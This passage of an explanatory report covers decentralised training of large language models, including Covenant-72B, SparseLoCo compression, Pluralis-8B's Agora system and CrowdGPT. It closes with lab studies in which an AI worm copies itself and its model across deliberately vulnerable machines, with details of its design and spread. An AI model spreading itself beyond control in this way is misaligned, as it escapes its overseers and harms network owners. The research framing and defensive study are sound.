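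By late 2026 Prime Intellect was mainly a cloud company. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls it a "neocloud", a newer type of company that rents out computing power for AI, and reports that investors valued it at $1 billion in July. According to its funding announcement, published by Intel Capital, the company has over 6,000 customers and offers services for training, improving and running models. Bishop (2026), in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*, reports that it bought Moondream in October, largely for technology that makes models run faster.

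Prime Intellect also offers Prime Agent, a program that coordinates AI agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how over 2,000 agents rewrote the program in two weeks using the company's cloud services. The company still trains open models, but the distributed run it announced in 2025 does not appear to have taken place.

### How far the nodes were from weak devices

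None of these runs relied on weak devices. The table compares the graphics memory of their nodes with the 8 GB in a common gaming PC.

| Run | Node | Graphics memory | Compared with 8 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 | Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 80 times |
| INTELLECT-2, example of a sufficient machine | PC with four RTX 3090s | 96 GB | 12 times |
| SYNTHETIC-2, largest servers | Server with eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 141 times |
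| SYNTHETIC-2, gaming cards | One RTX 3090 or 4090 | 24 GB | 3 times |

INTELLECT-1's servers also had connections of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, at least eight times a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange moves about 20 GB over each connection. At the household speed, that would take 44 minutes, longer than the 38 minutes the servers spent computing between exchanges. But slower machines would also take longer to compute, so home connections would have slowed training without being the main obstacle.

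Memory would have been a much bigger problem. One copy of INTELLECT-1 in training would fill 20 graphics cards with 8 GB each, even before counting activations. A computer joining the run would also need almost four and a half hours to download the 120 GB of parameters and optimizer state from another home, longer than the four hours a day assumed earlier for a gaming PC.

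## Covenant-72B: a training run open to anonymous participants

Prime Intellect approved the contributors to INTELLECT-1 in advance. Covenant-72B, which the start-up Covenant AI trained in 2025 and 2026, let anyone join or leave without giving a name. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a dense model with 72.7 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the run took

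6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 needed.

Each participant, or peer, trained a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy takes up 1.16 TB, as much memory as 145 gaming cards with 8 GB each. The organisers therefore expected every peer to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips with about 180 GB of memory each. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent for such a server at about $50 an hour. The run had 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes, or at least 91 days, so a peer that stayed throughout would have paid roughly $109,000. Cruz, who works on a rival project, argues that almost nobody can join at that price, even if the rules allow it.

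### SparseLoCo: sending only the largest changes

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, and SparseLoCo also makes them very small. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced the method. In Covenant-72B, one round went as follows:

1. As in DiLoCo, each peer i trained alone, here for 30 steps, and computed the difference Δᵢ between the shared parameters θ and its own.
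2. It added this difference to a store eᵢ of changes it had not yet sent, after shrinking the store by 5%:

uᵢ = 0.95 · eᵢ + Δᵢ

3. It divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picked the 64 largest changes in each block, positive or negative.
4. It rounded each of these to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and uploaded them with their positions as the message sᵢ.
5. It kept everything it had not sent, including the rounding errors, for later rounds:

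eᵢ = uᵢ − sᵢ

6. It downloaded the other peers' messages, averaged all k of them and updated the shared parameters:

θ ← θ − α · (1/k) · Σᵢ sᵢ

The outer learning rate α was 1 for most of the run.

Steps 2 and 5 are called error feedback. Suppose one parameter changes by 0.01 every round, but a change must reach 0.05 to be among the 64 largest in its block. The stored change grows to 0.0195 in the second round, 0.0285 in the third and 0.053 in the sixth, when the peer sends it. Small changes that keep the same direction are therefore eventually sent, while changes that keep reversing cancel out in the store.

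Each of the 64 values sent from a block takes 14 bits, 12 of them for its position. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of the 131,072 that 4,096 numbers take at 32 bits each, a compression ratio of 146. Because peers also took 30 local steps between exchanges, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent a full gradient at every step.

Sending only some of the values clearly damaged the model in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments. Sarfi and colleagues found the same when they combined this kind of selection with DiLoCo's outer momentum. They suspect that the momentum keeps repeating the few large changes until these dominate the updates. SparseLoCo drops the outer momentum. Its store of unsent changes has a similar effect because it also builds up changes that point the same way over several rounds.

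In tests on a model with 512 million parameters, eight nodes exchanged data every 15 steps. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 while sending 3.1% of the values, compared with 2.69 for data parallelism and 2.76 for DiLoCo. Picking those values at random raised the loss to 2.98. Rounding them to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but training failed with 1 bit.

Covenant-72B used harsher settings, sending 1.6% of the values every 30 steps with up to 20 peers. In the most similar small tests, which had 16 nodes, SparseLoCo also sent 1.6% of the values. Its loss was 2.76 with 15 local steps, about the same as DiLoCo's, but with 50 local steps it was 2.92, compared with 2.87 for DiLoCo. The large run probably lost some quality too. In the small tests, loss also rose with the number of nodes, from 2.78 with eight to 2.88 with 32, using 50 local steps and the best share of values for each group size.

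### How much bandwidth the peers needed

Lidin and colleagues report that in each round, peers computed for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds on everything else, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's servers, spread across three continents, spent about 83% of their time computing, with a much smaller model. According to the paper, the peers' connections carried at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up.

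These figures seem inconsistent. With the compression described above, each message is about 2 GB, which takes almost two and a half minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. A peer also had to download up to 19 other messages, or 38 GB, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. At those speeds, the peers would have spent only about 62% of the time computing. The reported 70 seconds would be much more plausible if the speeds were in megabytes per second. The peers would then have had connections of several gigabits per second.

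The downloads also grow with the number of peers, because each peer sends a different selection of changes and every peer needs all of them. With 1,000 peers, each would have to download 2 TB per round unless a central machine added up the messages first. Even if a home computer had enough memory to take part, downloading would be harder than uploading, because it could upload its own 2 GB in under five minutes.

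### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B and several other models. These percentage scores are for questions asked without worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's scores are lower than in its own report.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
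| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with a little over half the computation. Its lead on MMLU came entirely from a short final stage of training on higher-quality text, including instructions, mathematics and code, which raised the score from 62.5 to 67.1. Differences in training text may therefore explain as much of the result as the training method. Nobody trained the same model in one data centre for comparison, which would have been very expensive.

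Llama 2 dates from 2023. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. It is still far better than INTELLECT-1, probably mainly because it is much larger.

### Scoring the work of strangers

Anonymous peers might send useless updates, copy someone else's or try to sabotage the model. Covenant AI used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had tested on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A program called a validator tries out a peer's update Δ on a small sample of text D and measures how far the loss L falls:

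score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

The factor β makes the trial step smaller than a real one, which reduces noise. The validator can test only a few peers per round, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. It therefore ranks the peers tested in the same round and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess players' ratings are updated after every game.

To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text to train on. If an update lowers the loss more on the assigned text than on other text, for example by 0.006 versus 0.004, the peer probably trained on its assigned text. A copied update should lower the loss about equally on both. The validator keeps a running average of these comparisons and multiplies it by the peer's rating.

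The validator also runs checks that need less computation, and these cover more peers. It looks for updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format, and compares a few of each peer's parameters with its own to see whether the peer has fallen behind. In the 2025 version, each failure cut the peer's running average by a quarter. The software also rescaled the updates so that no peer could dominate their average by sending huge numbers.

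In simulations, a peer that processed twice as much text earned a higher rating, and a peer's rating dropped quickly if it fell three rounds behind. But the 2025 paper acknowledges that some malicious behaviour could go undetected, and that a bad update could do damage before the validator lowered the sender's score. An update that improved ordinary text prediction while also teaching the model something harmful might well pass.

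During the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the system used an average of 16.9 of these updates, with a cap of 20 per round. The surplus let a new peer take over quickly when another left. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues don't report how many of the unused updates were dishonest, faulty or surplus.

### What the blockchain did

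Peers registered on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants earn a cryptocurrency for AI work. The blockchain recorded their scores, paid them based on those scores and supplied a common clock for deadlines. Peers also posted on the blockchain the keys that let others read their uploads. In the 2025 version, payment rose with the square of a peer's lead over the lowest score, to encourage people to register one strong peer instead of several weak ones. This rule puts a large pool of small machines at a disadvantage.

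Every update went through storage that the peers rented from Cloudflare, a large internet company, rather than through the blockchain, so a failure or refusal of service there could have halted the run. The 2025 system also depended on one validator, the one with the most cryptocurrency at stake, to choose whose updates counted and to provide the saved copies of the model from which new peers started.

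Anyone with the hardware could contribute, but the run still depended on a few identifiable people and companies. The organisers chose the model, the training text, the software and the schedule. They lengthened the run when fewer peers than expected took part, and lowered α to 0.65 when progress stalled near the end. They did the final training for the chat version separately.

### The break with Bittensor

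Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the supposedly decentralised network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare accused Steeves of stopping payments to Covenant AI's projects and selling cryptocurrency to put pressure on the company. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports Steeves's reply that nobody in his position could stop payments. He said he had sold some holdings in the projects because they were not running, and acknowledged that such sales affect payments, so even by his account one large investor could change what participants earned.

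Dare said the company would continue its work elsewhere. On Bittensor, Steeves replaced its training system with a contest called Teutonic and promised a model with a trillion parameters, as TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports. The first result, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I*, was much smaller, with 8.6 billion parameters. It came from a 70-day contest that ended in August 2026. Each contestant trained alone, starting from the best model so far, and replaced that model if their own predicted text measurably better. This happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts.

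Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. However, contestants could train on any text, and the model's documentation doesn't say whether anyone checked that text for test questions. The contest also avoids the problem that SparseLoCo addresses, because the contestants' machines never have to train together and only pass on finished models.

### Psyche and Consilience

Nous Research, another company that develops open models, runs a training network called Psyche. Its largest run, Consilience 40B, trained a model with 40 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens, using only approved participants. The nodes exchanged data at every step but sent only the most important part of each update. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, sending just the sign of each selected value, not its size, shrank the messages by a further factor of more than three. The run used almost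 five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, but in Lidin and colleagues' comparison the model did worse on all seven tests, scoring 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the run had shown that training at this size works over the internet, and that the company would now train several new models with more emphasis on quality. Psyche later gave a better result in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, 24 nodes produced a model that beat a centrally trained version on a set of tests.

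### The distance to the largest models

The table compares these runs by the same six-FLOP rule. Pluralis Research and outside contributors trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards. That run used about a nineteenth of Covenant-72B's computation, going by the figures in *AGORA*. Orion-100B, Cruz's own project, split a larger model across single data-centre cards but stopped after two days to save money.

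| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Who could take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable card |
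| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 0.0011 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Nobody outside the project |

In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020. That is about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the largest models overall. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

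Decentralised training does not appear to have kept up that pace in 2026. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest decentralised runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another 20-fold increase would have required a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, and no public run seems to have come close. If the largest centralised runs grew fivefold again, the gap is now about 5,000-fold. This is a rough guess, since one unusually large decentralised run could narrow the gap.

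The gap in computing speed may also have been larger than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 300 times slower than the largest data centres. But under the settings in the Covenant-72B paper, each peer processed 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Seventeen peers would reach about 7 × 10¹⁶, more than 4,000 times slower than those data centres.

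Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The largest data centres hold less than 2% of the world's AI chips, and many of the rest may be idle for long periods. However, Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough of these chips to match the largest training runs this decade. Regulators who rely on large data centres to enforce their rules would be unable to enforce them on smaller models that scattered participants can train.

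## Pluralis-8B: training a model split across consumer graphics cards

Each contributor to Pluralis-8B needed only one graphics card. Pluralis Research, the company that organised the run, divided the model by layers, so each contributor held only about a tenth of it. Anyone could take part in Covenant-72B, but each peer trained a full copy of the model and so needed a server with eight data-centre chips. The Pluralis-8B run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and is the closest any documented training run has come to using a pool of ordinary machines.

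In an earlier public run, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. This run was probably Node0, the predecessor that Avraham and colleagues describe. In Node0, machines holding the same layers had to finish exchanging gradients before every training step, and waiting for these exchanges became the main bottleneck.

### SWARM parallelism: several machines for every stage

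SWARM parallelism, which Ryabinin and colleagues proposed in 2023, arranges machines for training much as Petals does for inference. Several machines hold each group of layers, or stage, and each piece of text takes its own route through the stages, such as the third machine in stage 1 and then the eighth in stage 2.

This approach gets easier as models get wider, meaning that each token's list of activations gets longer. A layer has roughly 12 · d² parameters, where d is the width, so the arithmetic per token grows with the square of d. The message between stages has only d numbers per token. The ratio of computation to communication is therefore proportional to

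(L · d²) / (d / c) = L · d · c

where L is the number of layers on the machine and c is the factor by which the software compresses the message. At Pluralis-8B's width of 5,120, four layers need about 2.5 billion operations per token in the forward pass, and the uncompressed message has 5,120 numbers. At twice the width, they would need 10 billion operations for a message of 10,240 numbers. The same card would then need only half the bandwidth to stay busy. Delay also matters less, because a round trip of fixed length takes up a smaller share of a longer computation.

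Larger models also need more stages if the cards stay the same, which adds network trips. The formula assumes a dense model, but the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which benefit much less from this effect. A machine holding part of DeepSeek-V3 would do only about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would do for an equally large part of a dense model.

### Workers and trainers

Agora, the system that Pluralis built for the run, resembles SWARM but changes what the machines exchange and when. It divided Pluralis-8B's 32 layers into seven stages, with six layers in the first, four in each of the five middle stages and six in the last. Training went as follows:

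1. A program called a trainer took a piece of text with 4,096 tokens. Trainers hold no parameters and need no graphics card.
2. The trainer sent the text to a worker, a machine with one graphics card, in the first stage. It received the activations and passed them to a worker in the next stage, and so on until the last stage computed the error.
3. The trainer went back through the same workers in reverse order. It sent each one its original input again, together with the gradient from the stage after it, and the worker computed the gradient for its own layers.
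4. When a stage had processed 2,048 pieces of text, or about 8.4 million tokens, each of its workers updated its own copy of the layers, using only the gradients it had computed itself.

Workers keep nothing about a piece of text between the forward and backward passes, so they must repeat the forward pass before computing the gradient. This adds about a third to the arithmetic but saves graphics memory. It also makes workers easier to replace, because the trainer holds the activations.

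For the forward pass, the trainer picks the worker with the least accumulated work, measured in estimated time. A machine twice as fast as another therefore gets about twice as many pieces. This time includes network delay, so a fast card on a distant connection counts as a slow one.

The network ran 745 trainers at once, each handling one piece of text at a time. It processed about 41 pieces per second, so each piece took an average of 18 seconds to go through all the stages and back. During that time, the cards also worked on the other 744 pieces.

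The backward pass had to go through the same workers as the forward pass. The parameters of workers in the same stage diverge between averaging rounds, so a different worker would compute the gradient from slightly different parameters. Avraham and colleagues tested this on a model with about 1 billion parameters. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher when the trainers chose workers for the backward pass independently of the forward pass.

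The team also had to change gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. Normally, the software measures the gradient of the whole model and scales it down if its length exceeds 1. That would force all seven stages to wait for each other at every step. Agora instead gives each stage its own limit of 1/√7, or about 0.38, because seven gradients of that length combine to a total length of 1. The last stage's limit is twice as high because its gradients are consistently larger.

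### Sending 51 numbers instead of 5,120

Without compression, the activations for one piece of text would contain

4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits

At 200 megabits per second, sending them to the next stage would take 3.4 seconds. The middle stages typically needed about 0.28 seconds to process a piece of text, so the cards would have spent most of their time waiting.

Agora shrinks the message by restricting what the layers can produce. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which each stage sends to the next. Suppose the total is a list of four numbers, and each layer may add only multiples of (1, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 3). The sum of any number of layers' outputs is then a times the first list plus b times the second, for some numbers a and b. The sender can transmit just a and b, and the receiver can rebuild all four numbers exactly.

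Pluralis's researchers call a model designed this way a subspace network. In Pluralis-8B, about 51 such basic directions take the place of the two in the example. If X is the running total, F a fixed part that both machines already know, and U the table of directions, the sender transmits

Y = (X − F) · U

and the receiver computes X = Y · Uᵀ + F. The message shrinks about 100-fold to 6.7 million bits, which takes 0.03 seconds at 200 megabits per second. Gradients travelling backward shrink by the same factor.

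The transmission loses no information, but the restriction could limit what the model learns. Each layer can still compute with a wide range of internal values, but its output is limited to the same 51 directions as every other layer's. The restriction also leaves Pluralis-8B with 8.6 billion parameters, while an unrestricted model with the same dimensions would have about 12 billion.

The number of directions may not have to grow as fast as the model. The team's 1-billion-parameter model used 40 directions at a width of 2,048, a 51-fold compression. Pluralis-8B was two and a half times as wide but used about 1.3 times as many directions. Avraham and colleagues point out that two models are too few to establish a trend.

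### Averaging a twentieth of the weights at a time

Workers in the same stage have to average their parameters now and then, or they will end up with different models. DiLoCo's nodes average all their changes after many local steps. Agora's workers average only 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, choosing a different 5% each time, so they take 400 steps to average every parameter once. This requires 1/400 as much data as exchanging all the parameters at every step.

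The exchange runs in the background while the workers continue training, so their parameters change before the average comes back. Agora therefore applies the average as a correction:

new value = current value + (average − value sent)

Suppose a worker sends a parameter as 0.50 and the average is 0.46. If training has meanwhile moved the worker's own value to 0.51, the new value is 0.51 + (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.47. Overwriting the worker's value with 0.46 would erase the 0.01 that training added in the meantime.

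In each middle stage, only the four machines run by Pluralis did the averaging. Each handled a quarter of the data, collected the contributors' values, and gave more weight to workers that had processed more text. If a contributor failed to send its values in time, the others continued without it. A contributor that failed to receive part of the result kept its own values for those parameters until they were next averaged.

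Such failures were common during the run. In one middle stage the team examined, the four averaging machines received 99 to 100% of the data on average, but contributors often missed the results from one of them. In many rounds, at least one worker received nothing. The failures had no measurable effect on the loss.

To find out how many failures training can tolerate, the team deliberately made workers fail while training the 1-billion-parameter model. Learning slowed sharply while fewer than about 85% of the workers completed each round, and it recovered once the faulty ones were gone. So in the public run, any worker that failed two of its last three rounds shut itself down. In another test on the small model, some workers processed a tenth as much text as others, and the loss stayed close to that of a run with equal workers.

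### Results of the run

Over the 40 days, 330 contributor machines helped train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. Pluralis capped contributors at 60 at a time, although the number occasionally went slightly over. The team counted 669 joins and 607 departures, including machines that left and came back. That is about one departure every 80 minutes, which implies that a machine stayed between three and four days on average.

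Demand far exceeded the cap. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 of them got in, typically after several hours of trying. More volunteers would not necessarily have made the run faster, because the copies of a stage become harder to keep alike as their number grows. Pluralis avoided adding machines to the last stage for this reason, even though that stage limited the speed of the whole network.

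Once it had settled, the network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the cards' advertised computing power, it was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100 chips training Llama 3.1 8B. By the same measure, about 26 H100s in one cluster could have done the work, or a little over three servers like those INTELLECT-1 used. The comparison counts only graphics cards, so it leaves out the computers that ran the 745 trainers.

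Large numbers of departures disrupted training temporarily. Around step 38,000, one middle stage lost so many machines that the whole pipeline slowed down. When many contributors left at once near step 40,000, the loss rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Each middle stage still had its four Pluralis machines, so no stage could lose all its copies when volunteers left.

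The final loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared the run with a reference model trained on the same text in an ordinary cluster. The reference had a slightly lower loss, but it ran for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It used the same subspace compression and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the harm done by unequal machines, failed exchanges and departures, which was small, but can't measure the harm done by the compression.

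The best evidence on that question comes from the 1-billion-parameter model. The losses of two compressed versions matched that of a centrally trained reference over about 10,000 steps, but the researchers don't make clear whether the reference was trained without the subspace restriction. A proper test would train an unrestricted model of Pluralis-8B's size on the same text.

The quality of the finished model is also hard to judge. Pluralis had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to decline over 154,900 steps, but the run stopped at 60,000, when the rate was still about 63% of its peak. Loss usually falls further as the rate approaches zero, so the model would probably have reached a loss below 2.41 on the same text with a shorter schedule. Avraham and colleagues give no test scores that would allow a comparison with INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B.

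### How ordinary the machines were

Pluralis says contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards. Of the 330 machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, the most powerful gaming cards of their generations. Another 22% had an L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest had professional workstation cards.

Gaming cards were a minority of the machines online at any one time, falling from about 49% of active contributors in late May to about 40% by late June, when the L40S had become the most common model. The table compares the entry requirements with the machines that took part and the common gaming PC described earlier. The figure for the PC's main memory is typical.

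| | Minimum to join | Contributors | Common gaming PC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphics memory (VRAM) | 24 GB | about 46–51 GB on average | 8 GB |
| Main memory | 80 GB | 504 GB (median) | 16–32 GB |
| Bandwidth (megabits per second) | 200 (download) | 703 (median download) | 60 (upload) |
| Network delay | at most 80 ms | 28 ms (median) | depends on location |

Many contributors were probably renting machines in data centres. The strongest evidence is the 504 GB of main memory, which is normal for a server but which hardly any home computer has. Some of the "internet" connections in this run may therefore have been data-centre connections too.

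Some of the requirements could be looser. The published bandwidth estimate implies that a middle stage has about 0.9 billion parameters. An 8 GB card could probably hold two of its four layers, because Agora keeps the optimizer state in main memory. Splitting each middle stage in half would double the number of middle stages, so each text would pass through more machines. With stages of 0.9 billion parameters, a dense model with 405 billion parameters would need a route of about 450 machines.

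The bandwidth requirement may be even more flexible. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a contributor needs up to 186 megabits per second. Only 40 of these are for activations and gradients. The other 146 are for averaging, if each round has to finish in ten seconds. The actual run allowed 150 seconds, which would reduce the averaging to about 10 megabits per second and the total to about 50, slightly less than a typical household upload speed. In simulations at 50 and 100 megabits per second, more rounds were incomplete than at 200, but nearly all the data still arrived.

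Contributors with more bandwidth processed no more text than those near the minimum, but delay was linked to a clear difference. Machines with delays under 20 milliseconds processed about 98 pieces of text per minute, compared with 58 for those with delays of 60 to 80 milliseconds. Part of this difference comes from the graphics cards, since half the machines closest to the trainers had an L40S and none of the most distant ones did.

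Short visits would be a bigger problem for home computers. A newcomer starts from a saved copy of its stage, which is usually out of date. For 400 steps it only receives averages, until it has refreshed every parameter once. For another 100 steps it processes real text to rebuild its optimizer's running averages, but its results don't count. At about 50 seconds per step, the 500 steps take almost seven hours. A machine that leaves and returns has to start again, so a gaming PC that is on for four hours a day would never contribute anything, and one that is on for eight hours would contribute for about an hour. The wait would be longer on a slower network, because each step would take more time.

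### What Pluralis ran itself

Contributors could join only the middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on machines in a data centre and kept four of its own machines in every middle stage. The table shows the division of work during a stable period of the run. Waiting and computing times are medians for one batch of text on one machine.

| | First stage | Each middle stage | Last stage |
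| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | 8 from Pluralis | 4 from Pluralis, about 12 from contributors | 16 from Pluralis |
| Share of total computing power | 10% | 13–14% | 20% |
| Waiting for data | 19 ms | 128–150 ms | 23 ms |
| Computing | 293 ms | 255–306 ms | 501 ms |
| Share of the cards' theoretical speed | 39% | 19–22% | 36% |

The first and last stages together had 30% of the computing power, which matches the total for 24 RTX PRO 6000 cards, a workstation model with 96 GB of memory. If the 20 Pluralis machines in the middle stages had the same card, the company supplied about 56% of the computing power and the volunteers 44%. The middle stages used a much smaller share of their cards' computing power, partly because Pluralis gave them spare capacity so that machines leaving would not slow the run.

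A single program, the Authorizer, controlled admission. It checked each new machine's hardware, connection and software, assigned it to the stage that most needed help, and issued a digital pass that other machines could verify. The passes expired after a short time, so Pluralis could expel a machine by not renewing its pass. The company also stored the saved copies that contributors started from, and it apparently ran the trainers, since its engineers stopped and reassigned them when they ran out of text.

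Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized and needed specific Pluralis machines. They aim to build a system without central control, in which no participant ever has the complete model. In this run, no contributor had the complete model, but Pluralis had a copy of every stage. Anyone able to shut down Pluralis's machines could have ended the run.

Removing these central parts would be difficult because they compensated for the volunteers' unreliability. If a machine that does the averaging disappears in the middle of a round, no machine in its stage gets an average for the parameters it was handling. Coordination also suffered when it relied on volunteers. The machines kept track of each other through distributed hash tables, as Petals servers do. After volunteers joined, looking up or storing an entry took nine to ten times as long, and the tables handled fewer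 requests even though they had twice as many members.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Agora's compression has to be part of the model from the start. It is hard to apply to an existing open model, because the model's activations don't stay within 51 directions. In September 2026, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, proposed a different method for fine-tuning such models (*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*).

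The system sets 95% of the activations between stages to zero and sends only the rest. The sending and receiving machines generate the same random pattern from a shared formula, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the positions of the remaining values. The backward pass uses the same pattern for the gradients. Random selection works better here than keeping the largest values, because random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, while always dropping the small values consistently pushes training in the wrong direction.

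The gradients are still very noisy, so a second, smaller group of machines occasionally processes text with complete activations. This is slow, and its gradients arrive 20 to 25 steps late, but the main group doesn't wait for them. The software keeps a running average of these cleaner gradients and finds the directions in which they consistently point. Each direction gets a factor

f = s / (s + τ)

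where s is its strength in the cleaner gradients and τ is a constant. With τ at 1, a direction with a strength of 9 gets a factor of 0.9, and one with a strength of 0.1 gets 0.09. A gradient is a table of numbers with directions for both its rows and its columns, so the software multiplies each component by two factors. A component that is strong in both keeps 81% of its size, while one that is weak in both keeps less than 1%. The optimizer then uses a blend of the original and the filtered gradient.

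Late gradients are useful in fine-tuning because the model changes slowly and mostly in a few directions. According to the researchers' analysis, neither is true when a model is trained from scratch, so the correction should not help there.

Ramasinghe and colleagues report that compressing the traffic between stages made training up to nine times as fast over connections of about 200 megabits per second. When they also compressed the exchange between copies, using Streaming DiLoCo and a second method, training was more than 40 times as fast, and the models performed as well as those trained without compression. These speedups are relative to uncompressed training over the same slow connections, so they don't measure how close the system comes to the speed of a data centre.

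Fine-tuning needs far less computation than training a new model, so it is a more plausible job for a scattered pool of computers. But it can still need as much memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, updating all of a 100-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 TB, or 67 cards of 24 GB, before counting activations. Training only a small set of added parameters avoids most of this memory use, and Ramasinghe and colleagues say their method can be combined with that approach.

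### CrowdGPT: a model small enough for one card

CrowdGPT, a volunteer project from 2026, instead uses a very small model. Participants are to download the same starting weights and train them together on their own computers. The project's first model has 24 layers and a width of 1,536, according to its *Crowd-v1* page. The page describes the weights as random and ready for training, so the model can't yet produce coherent text.

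The page gives two parameter counts, 657,787,392 and about 502 million. Calculating from the listed dimensions gives exactly the larger count. The smaller one fits the same design with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of 151,669, so it is probably left over from an earlier version.

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.3 GB. Training needs about 10.5 GB before activations, slightly more than a common 8 GB gaming card has, but some of that can go into main memory. These are the lowest memory requirements of any training project discussed here, low enough that the model doesn't need a network of computers at all. With 20 tokens of text per parameter, training would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single gaming card sustaining 50 trillion operations per second could do in 12 days.

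## Two experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines

CrowdGPT's model needs only one gaming card. Two laboratory studies from 2026 used much larger models that still fit on a single machine. In both, an AI system copied itself from computer to computer without human help, though the target computers were deliberately vulnerable. These studies come closer than any of the projects above to a model spreading beyond anyone's control.

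### A worm that brings its own model

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to plan its actions. The team, led from the University of Toronto, ran it only on an isolated network of virtual machines.

The worm consists of an openly available language model and an agent program, which sends queries to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The model needs a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, while the agent program needs no graphics card. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable card, it is meant to install a copy of the model there. Weaker machines run only the agent program and send their queries to a machine that has the model. If that machine is overloaded or becomes unavailable, the queries go to another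 one.

The researchers designated five of the test network's 33 hosts as machines with graphics cards. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm spread to 20.4 hosts on average, or 62% of the network. It took about five days to reach half the hosts, which is slow for a worm. The researchers attribute the pace to the hundreds of model queries that each target required.

In these runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of graphics cards outside the test network, not on captured machines, because the team had only 30 cards for 15 simultaneous experiments. Capturing one of the five designated hosts let the worm start extra copies of the agent program but gave it no real graphics card. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster than it would have from a single card. Every query also reached the pool through the first infected machine, so the runs didn't test their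 claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

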